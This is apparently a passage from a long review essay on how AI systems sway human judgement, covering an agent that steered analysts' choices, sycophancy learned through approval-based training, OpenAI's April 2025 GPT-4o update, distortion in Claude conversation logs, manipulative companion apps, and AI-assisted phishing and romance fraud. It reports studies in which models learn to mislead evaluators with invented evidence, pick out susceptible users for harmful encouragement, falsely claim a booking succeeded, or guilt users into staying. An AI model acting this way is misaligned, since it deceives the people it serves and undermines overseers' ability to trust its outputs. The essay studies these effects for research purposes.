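| | Without AI (11 people) | With the agent (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws in method or code | 55% | 6% |
| Median time | 90 minutes | 65 minutes |

These percentages correspond to about six people out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI rather than being assigned to, so they may have differed from the others in skill, habits or motivation. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent.

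If even half of it did, a rule against using the agent would be a poor response. Analysts would go back to using their own judgement on questions with no right answer, but they would also go back to making many errors on questions that have one. The cooperative's board would probably prefer a sound analysis that includes a preference picked up from the agent to a flawed one that was entirely the analyst's own.

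Other work suggests that the benefit depends on how people use the agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud as they worked through a data-science test with the same AI agent. A large American company uses the test in hiring. Participants who delegated more of the work to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, so counting completed tasks would have favored less reliable work.

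### Whether expertise protects

The experts in Iqbal's study more often resisted this trade-off. They broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output closely, so they finished less. Similarly, in Anthropic's own data on Claude Code, people who know the subject of their project succeed more often and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings, while coding skill matters less.

In the coin-flip trial, however, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and distrust of AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家. This is only limited evidence that expertise doesn't help, because almost all the analysts were trained in the same methods and 90 per cent called themselves proficient or expert, which left few novices for comparison. Fifty people are also too few to detect a moderate difference between subgroups. The high overall rate is more informative,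 because it shows that people with this much training still followed the agent most of the time.

The two sets of results are consistent if expertise protects mainly against errors. An expert can find the flaw in an invalid solution, but one who carefully checks a defensible choice will correctly conclude that it is fine. Requarth similarly distinguishes noticing that a suggestion is wrong from noticing that one's whole view of a problem has shifted. A scientist can reject every comment an AI makes on a grant proposal and still end up thinking about the questions it raised instead of their own.

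The mammogram study fits this account less well, since a missed tumour is plainly an error and the best readers missed more of them. The difference may be whether the machine gives an expert something to examine. The analysts in Iqbal's study could examine the agent's output in detail, but a radiologist has no such output when the software fails to mark a tumour.

Knowing how AI works is a different kind of expertise, and there is some evidence that it can make people overconfident. In a 2025 study that Requarth describes, people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about how they had done but judged their performance less accurately. The participants were not lawyers working on real cases, so the study is limited evidence about how a law firm should check its documents.

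Requarth would most like to see a study that follows scientists over time as they use AI in their own field, which nobody has done yet. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code, but it is designed to measure their productivity.

### The independence of a reviewer

An organisation that asks a person to approve an AI's work usually wants a second judgement. In the coin-flip trial, it would mostly have received the agent's judgement with a person's name on it. According to KIberblick, the researchers warn that a signature under a recommendation is becoming less reliable evidence that someone formed an independent view.

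Adding more reviewers helps less if they all use the same model. Suppose ten teams analyse the same question and, without AI, each is equally likely to choose either of two methods. The chance that at least nine of them agree is about 2 per cent. If all ten use an agent that favours the same method, and each team follows it 86 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 58 per cent. An outsider would naturally take such agreement as strong evidence for the method, although it came largely from the shared agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus. Anthropic's economists raise the same worry in a report on 1,260 quantitative social scientists, writing that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society.

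The concern extends to AI safety research, which Herdağdelen and colleagues mention specifically. Someone who tests whether a model is dangerous has to judge which tasks to include, how to score a partial success and how many attempts to allow. Researchers increasingly make these judgements with the help of an AI agent. The trial suggests that if a model favoured options that made it look safe, competent people would often go along with it and then defend the choices as their own. It gives no evidence that models do favour such options.

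Software review has the same weakness. The trial was about data analysis, but KIberblick points out that programmers make similar decisions when they choose a library or design a database. Reviewers who look only for bugs won't detect an agent's influence on such decisions, because the code may be correct. To notice it, they have to know which alternatives the agent passed over. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 researchers, suggests that people who check an agent's work may also need to know which sources it left out and whether it followed the method they asked for.

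The paper on the trial proposes several changes. Agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Tools could show decision points as the work goes on, and analysts could state their assumptions. Organisations should decide which questions need a person's judgement and allow time for it. The paper also calls for ways to measure deference, because people's own accounts of it are unreliable. Turner suggests putting some of this into practice with a file of standing instructions that tells the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

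The trial suggests that presenting both sides is the more promising proposal, because the agent rarely explained why a competent person might prefer the other option, and many analysts never asked. A model could still make one argument sound better than the other, so someone would have to check that the two were equally strong. Asking for the user's view first would address the many decisions in which the agent spoke before the analyst had taken a position. But it would probably not be enough by itself, because the analysts who did take a position gave it up more often than not once the agent disagreed.

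## What models learn when they are trained on human approval

The agent in the coin-flip trial took sides because researchers had told it to. A model can also learn persuasive habits that nobody asked for. The selection argument predicts that this will happen when developers train a model on human approval, because people sometimes approve of an answer for bad reasons. Since 2023, several teams have tested this prediction on real ratings and models, mostly by studying sycophancy (undue agreement and flattery).

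### From ratings to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then train it to imitate example answers written by people or other models. Training on human approval usually comes after that, in three steps.

1. Raters see a question with two answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means 73 per cent.
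3. The language model answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The last step uses a reward model instead of people, and that model has learned whatever people tend to choose, including their mistakes.

Even a slight bias among raters can make a model agree with users much more often. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equal, raters pick the one that agrees with the user 56 per cent of the time. The reward model will learn to give agreement a bonus of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points. Under Shapira and colleagues' idealised formula, a model that agreed in 10 per cent of its answers before this training would agree in 27 per cent afterwards if the strength of training, β, was 5, and in 55 per cent if it was 10.

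### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters favour answers that match the user's beliefs, using 15,000 real comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and measured how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

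The team then tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery doesn't explain their errors. They had no internet access and often couldn't tell which answer was right. Training on approval can therefore reward a model for sounding right as well as for agreeing with the user.

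All five assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested were sycophantic. They praised a piece of writing more if the user claimed to like it, and one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user doubted its answer. The link to human approval was less consistent. Some forms of sycophancy grew while Anthropic trained Claude 2 against its reward model, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. In a separate test, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made some forms less common.

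Agreement is also often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) count agreement as sycophancy only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification. They compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three sets of human ratings.

| Ratings | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
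|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, a public voting site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was modest, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to do, which would give developers some control over it.

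### More convincing, but no more correct

Sharma and colleagues showed that raters can mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether the three steps above, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), make models better at exploiting this mistake. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

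In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

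| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more correct. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. After training, the reading model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' tests.

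When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models did improve, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not the training method. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing in this study.

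The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval than the other two. The team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available, to imitate how evaluators checked them. The scores from this substitute correlated with human judgements almost as strongly as two people's judgements correlated with each other (0.59 and 0.63). The evaluators also had short time limits and might have caught more errors with an afternoon to spare, though many reviewers outside the study are also in a hurry.

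### When the users do the rating

A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question, so the model can learn only what works on raters in general. Users rate answers to their own questions, often after telling the model a good deal about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied what a model might do with that information by training Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

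The users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky choice or a political discussion. In each setting, the researchers had users reward a kind of bad behaviour, and the model learned it. For example, it encouraged people to give in to an addiction and claimed that a failed booking had gone through.

In the emotional-support setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behave properly with everyone else. It identified the susceptible users from background information hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result didn't depend on that particular hint.

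Ordinary testing would probably miss this. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with a user group that was 2 per cent susceptible scored the same as before training. Adding general safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of booking.

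The users in the study were simulated, and the researchers decided which behaviour these users would reward. The study therefore shows that training can find a susceptible minority if one exists and its ratings are used in training, but not how large that minority is. Real users' ratings of harmful conversations are better evidence of its size.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About six months later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update combined several changes. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, while others concerned the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which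 had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

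OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

That user trial was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model, which is close to what the new reward signal measured. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would therefore do well in the trial. OpenAI overruled the testers, whose unease was the evidence least dependent on users' approval.

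OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials go well, and that it will test for sycophancy before release. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Neither post includes measurements, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

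### What agreement does to users

Sycophancy didn't end with that update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in *Science*, found that 11 models from several companies endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

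The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either endorsing or critical.

| Effect of endorsement compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43% and 62% higher | 25% higher |
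| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% and 28% lower | 10% lower |

A warmer tone didn't change these effects, and neither did telling people that a human had written the reply. People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated the endorsing replies as better and were about 13 per cent more inclined to come back for advice, which gives developers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

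These experiments had no comparison group without advice, so part of the difference could come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included such a group. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to give away, and first said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted a chatbot, which offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would drive them further apart. A version told to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chatbot.

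Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned useful things from slanted advice and allowed for the slant. That is plausible for an investment decision, where the chatbot has facts that the user lacks. When the user asks about a quarrel, nearly all the chatbot's information comes from them, so it may have much less to offer besides approval. The two studies can both be right, and together they suggest that sycophancy is most harmful where the user is the only source of evidence.

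### Sycophancy in newer models

If human approval were the main cause of sycophancy, most of it should appear when developers start training on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured whether the model dropped a correct answer when the user objected, whether it echoed the user's opinions, and how much its personal advice flattered the user. The table shows the scores averaged over the three models.

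| Test | After learning to predict text | After imitating example answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Echoing opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on human preferences. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This result fits Shapira and colleagues' proof that such training can amplify a tendency but can't create one. Some of the responsibility therefore shifts from raters to developers, who choose the example answers.

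This doesn't rule out raters' biases as a cause, though. Larger models already trained on human preferences wrote many of the example answers, and those answers may have passed the biases on. The three models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Products that store information about their users may therefore be more sycophantic than they appear in tests without user profiles.

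There are signs of improvement. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by Willison (2026), who blogs about language models. Anthropic then added new training data on relationship guidance. Its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often on that subject as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time.

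Such rates are hard to compare between studies because each team defines sycophancy differently. *FIGS* (2026) re-examined 40 cases that one popular test had counted as a model giving in, and classified nine as valid corrections. Another test counts warmth as sycophancy even when it is appropriate, so a model could improve its score by becoming colder.

### Whether users want agreement

One might object that people are entitled to the answers they like, and that a company is being paternalistic when it overrides its customers' preferences for their own good. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did prefer the endorsing replies. The objection has some force, especially when the user is right or mainly wants comfort.

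But people don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also a little less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. Current models may already agree about as much as most users like.

Approving of an answer immediately also differs from endorsing it later. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the endorsing chatbots as "objective" or "fair", so some of them valued the advice for a quality it didn't have. In one test, Yang and colleagues retold a dispute from the other person's side and checked whether the model absolved both parties. Someone who learned that a chatbot would have cleared their opponent too would probably think less of its verdict. The AI-box gatekeeper who released the AI similarly came to regret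 it.

OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction follows this reasoning, but users' later approval is harder to collect than a thumbs-up, and sycophancy can distort it too. For example, a person who never apologised because a chatbot took their side may still be grateful for the advice a year later.

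## Records of deployed systems and field tests of fraud

Most people in the experiments so far had agreed to take part in a study, and they usually discussed a problem that researchers had chosen. Companies that run chatbots have records of people asking about their own problems, and these records cover far more conversations than any experiment. But nobody randomly assigned the users to different kinds of conversation, so it is much harder to tell what the chatbot caused.

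### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for three kinds of distortion a conversation might cause: false beliefs, moral judgements that aren't really the person's own, and actions that go against the person's values. Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion.

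A small Claude model first discarded conversations unlikely to involve distortion, such as requests for help with code. A larger one then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Distortion | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
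| Values | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. The model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader who always answered "mild" would pass it on every conversation except the severe ones. Small grading errors also have a large effect on the rates of rare events. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about 65 per cent of a 1-in-1,300 rate.

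Even a low rate can affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 daily conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

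Claude most often agreed too readily with something false that the user already suspected, and seldom invented the false belief itself. In some severe cases, users who thought they were under surveillance described everyday coincidences, and Claude treated these as proof. In these cases, the supposed conspiracy grew as the conversation went on. When users asked for moral judgements, Claude often judged the character of a partner or relative it knew only from the user's account. When they asked what to do, it often wrote complete messages that they seemed to send unchanged.

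Anthropic emphasises that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for such answers and rarely object to them. The transcripts support this, but a model that keeps giving people the agreement they look for still reinforces their confirmation bias, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### The rise over time and users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

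The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and new models would probably have caused a sudden jump. People also talked more about risky subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models alone could even cause such a rise. Suppose that 1,000 rated conversations include 50 worrying ones and 500 complaints about simple mistakes. If the model improves and the complaints halve, the total falls to 750 and the worrying share rises from 5 to 6.7 per cent, although the number of worrying conversations is still 50.

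Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. But ratings were below average when users seemed to have actually acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. These low ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified the cases, since they recognised many of them by the user's regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Someone who has just accepted a false explanation feels better informed, so developers can't detect the problem from a thumbs-up.

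Sharma and colleagues also checked whether training would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts that invited distorting replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a model of human preferences to pick the best answer. Picking answers this way didn't much change how common distorting replies were.

### What conversation logs cannot show

The researchers found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

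The logs also don't show what the same people would have done without Claude. Someone convinced that their colleagues are spying on them may have believed this for years, and might have found support for it on a web forum instead. Distortion was more common among users who seemed vulnerable, but a personal crisis can lead people both to rely on a chatbot and to misjudge their situation. The logs don't establish harm either. A message that ended a relationship may have been a mistake or a good decision, and one conversation rarely shows which.

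The study also counted only possible harm, not benefits. The conspiracy experiments found that a chatbot can weaken false beliefs as well as strengthen them, and the logs presumably include conversations in which it weakened them, so the net effect on users' beliefs is unknown. To measure it, a developer could randomly assign users to different versions of a model and interview them weeks later. Anthropic says that randomised trials and interviews would help give a fuller account.

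### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

In most of these conversations, Claude did what the user had asked. Companies that run companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have more reason to pressure users, because many earn money from advertising and subscriptions and so benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

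Researchers tested six popular apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, for example by trying to make the user feel guilty. The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across these five. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies.

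The audit can't show that the companies designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Users create many of the characters on such apps, so a possessive character may say possessive things because a user wrote it that way. Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to behave like this, although it also differs from the others in purpose and business model.

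De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The companion replied with either a plain farewell or one of the tactics. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
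|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Role-playing physical restraint | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that it is too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

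All five tactics kept people longer than the plain farewell. The most effective one, which exploits the fear of missing out, didn't make people more eager to quit. A company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would therefore tend to keep this tactic and drop the cruder ones, even if nobody there thought of it as manipulation. The company also wouldn't need to build up a relationship with users first, because in a further experiment with 1,160 people, the tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

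People's own ratings linked the extra messages to curiosity, when the companion hinted at something more, and to anger. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect, although several of the tactics seem designed to produce guilt. This evidence is weaker, because people rated their feelings only afterwards and the researchers couldn't assign feelings at random. In a sample of the conversations that continued, 75 per cent of people repeated that they wanted to leave and 43 per cent answered politely. Some reassured the chatbot as they left, much as people had treated ELIZA as a person.

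Even the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half, and the participants were paid and had not used the chatbot before. The experiments don't show whether such replies bring people back the next day, or how they affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

### AI-written phishing

Companion apps operate openly, but criminals use the same kinds of pressure through email while hiding who they are. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the email to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues measured how many people clicked a link in different kinds of email.

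| Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Control | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI alone | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

By this measure, AI had already caught up with experts in 2024, and human help added little. The AI was also noticeably faster at preparing and writing the emails. For an attacker, the time saved probably matters more than the click rate, because tailoring emails to thousands of people by hand is too slow.

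Older people are a common target of fraud. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. A Reuters journalist helped recruit and interview the volunteers. Twelve of them, or 11 per cent, clicked a link. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 18 per cent.

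That figure is much lower than 54 per cent, but the two tests aren't comparable. The earlier emails were tailored to each recipient, whereas the later ones came from shared templates. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more suspicious. The second test shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people. It included no emails written by people and no younger recipients, so it can't show whether AI-written phishing works better than phishing written by people, or whether age affected the results.

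Clicking a link is also only one step towards losing money. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that his bank had recently saved him from losing money in a real scam by declining the transaction.

Fraud of this kind exploits familiar biases, such as deference to a supposed government office or the tendency to rush before a deadline. In an account of the FBI's latest figures, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports the bureau's warning that fraudsters use emotion to create panic and rush decisions. These biases exist without AI, which mainly makes them easier to exploit with fluent text in the victim's own language.

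### Trust-building in romance fraud

In romance fraud, by contrast, the fraudster spends weeks or months becoming the victim's friend or partner before mentioning money, and often then recommends a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were victims of trafficking whom criminal groups had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, nearly all of it by text.

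All 34 insiders interviewed since late 2024 said they had used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a model running the whole fraud. Forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models, and the groups left the final request for money to their most skilled people. The price of AI has been falling, so forced labour may not remain cheaper.

The researchers also tested whether an AI could build the trust by itself. Twenty-two volunteers texted two partners for a week, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. They trusted the AI more, especially emotionally, and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. On the last day each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 per cent did so for the AI, compared with 18 per cent for the human.

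In a group this small, those percentages correspond to about ten people and four. The requests also differed, as the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training and did the job during their normal working day. Gressel and colleagues point out that real fraudsters have more practice and a desperate motive, so the AI might not beat them. The volunteers were also told to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, while a real target can stop replying.

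The evidence that people trusted the AI is stronger than the evidence that it did better than a human. Volunteers described the AI as a good listener who took an interest in everything they said. Some briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them accepted an ordinary excuse and carried on. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly. They had apparently noticed the signs and explained them away, as people often do with evidence against someone they like.

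### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest annual figures for the United States, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Type of complaint | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
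| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $0.93 billion |
| AI-related (overlaps with the others) | 22,364 | $0.89 billion |

The romance figure probably understates losses to the kind of fraud that Gressel and colleagues studied. The FBI also reports $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment scams, which it describes as long-term deceptions that often begin on social media or dating apps.

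People aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, about 57 per cent more than the nearly $4.9 billion that Heiding and Lermen cite for 2024. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives the rise as 37 per cent, but that figure is the increase in the number of complaints from this age group.

AI-related complaints accounted for about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, a type of fraud that cost victims about $118,000 each on average, with or without AI. The higher average loss therefore doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more costly.

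The same article says the FBI thinks the AI-related figures could be too low. That seems likely, because victims can report that AI was involved only if they know or suspect it, and a well-written message gives no sign of it. Many victims also never report their losses. If the insiders' accounts are typical, AI now plays some part in a large share of romance fraud.

But AI doesn't necessarily cause the losses in every fraud that involves it. A fraudster who uses ChatGPT to correct his grammar might have taken the same money without it, and some victims may only have guessed that AI was involved. The $893 million could therefore overstate the losses AI added, even if it greatly understates the losses from fraud involving AI. Total reported losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, but the figures don't separate the effect of AI from the effects of better-organised criminals, wider use of cryptocurrency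 or more frequent reporting.

### Losses that go unnoticed

Fraud statistics also depend on victims noticing their losses. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people may not notice when an AI agent gets them a poor deal. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Each employee described what they wanted in an interview, and the agents then bargained with one another without checking back with the employees.

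Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees judged the results of all four runs before learning which one would count.

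Opus agents got better prices than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, which are noticeable differences given the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Yet employees rated the fairness of the deals almost the same, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fair midpoint.

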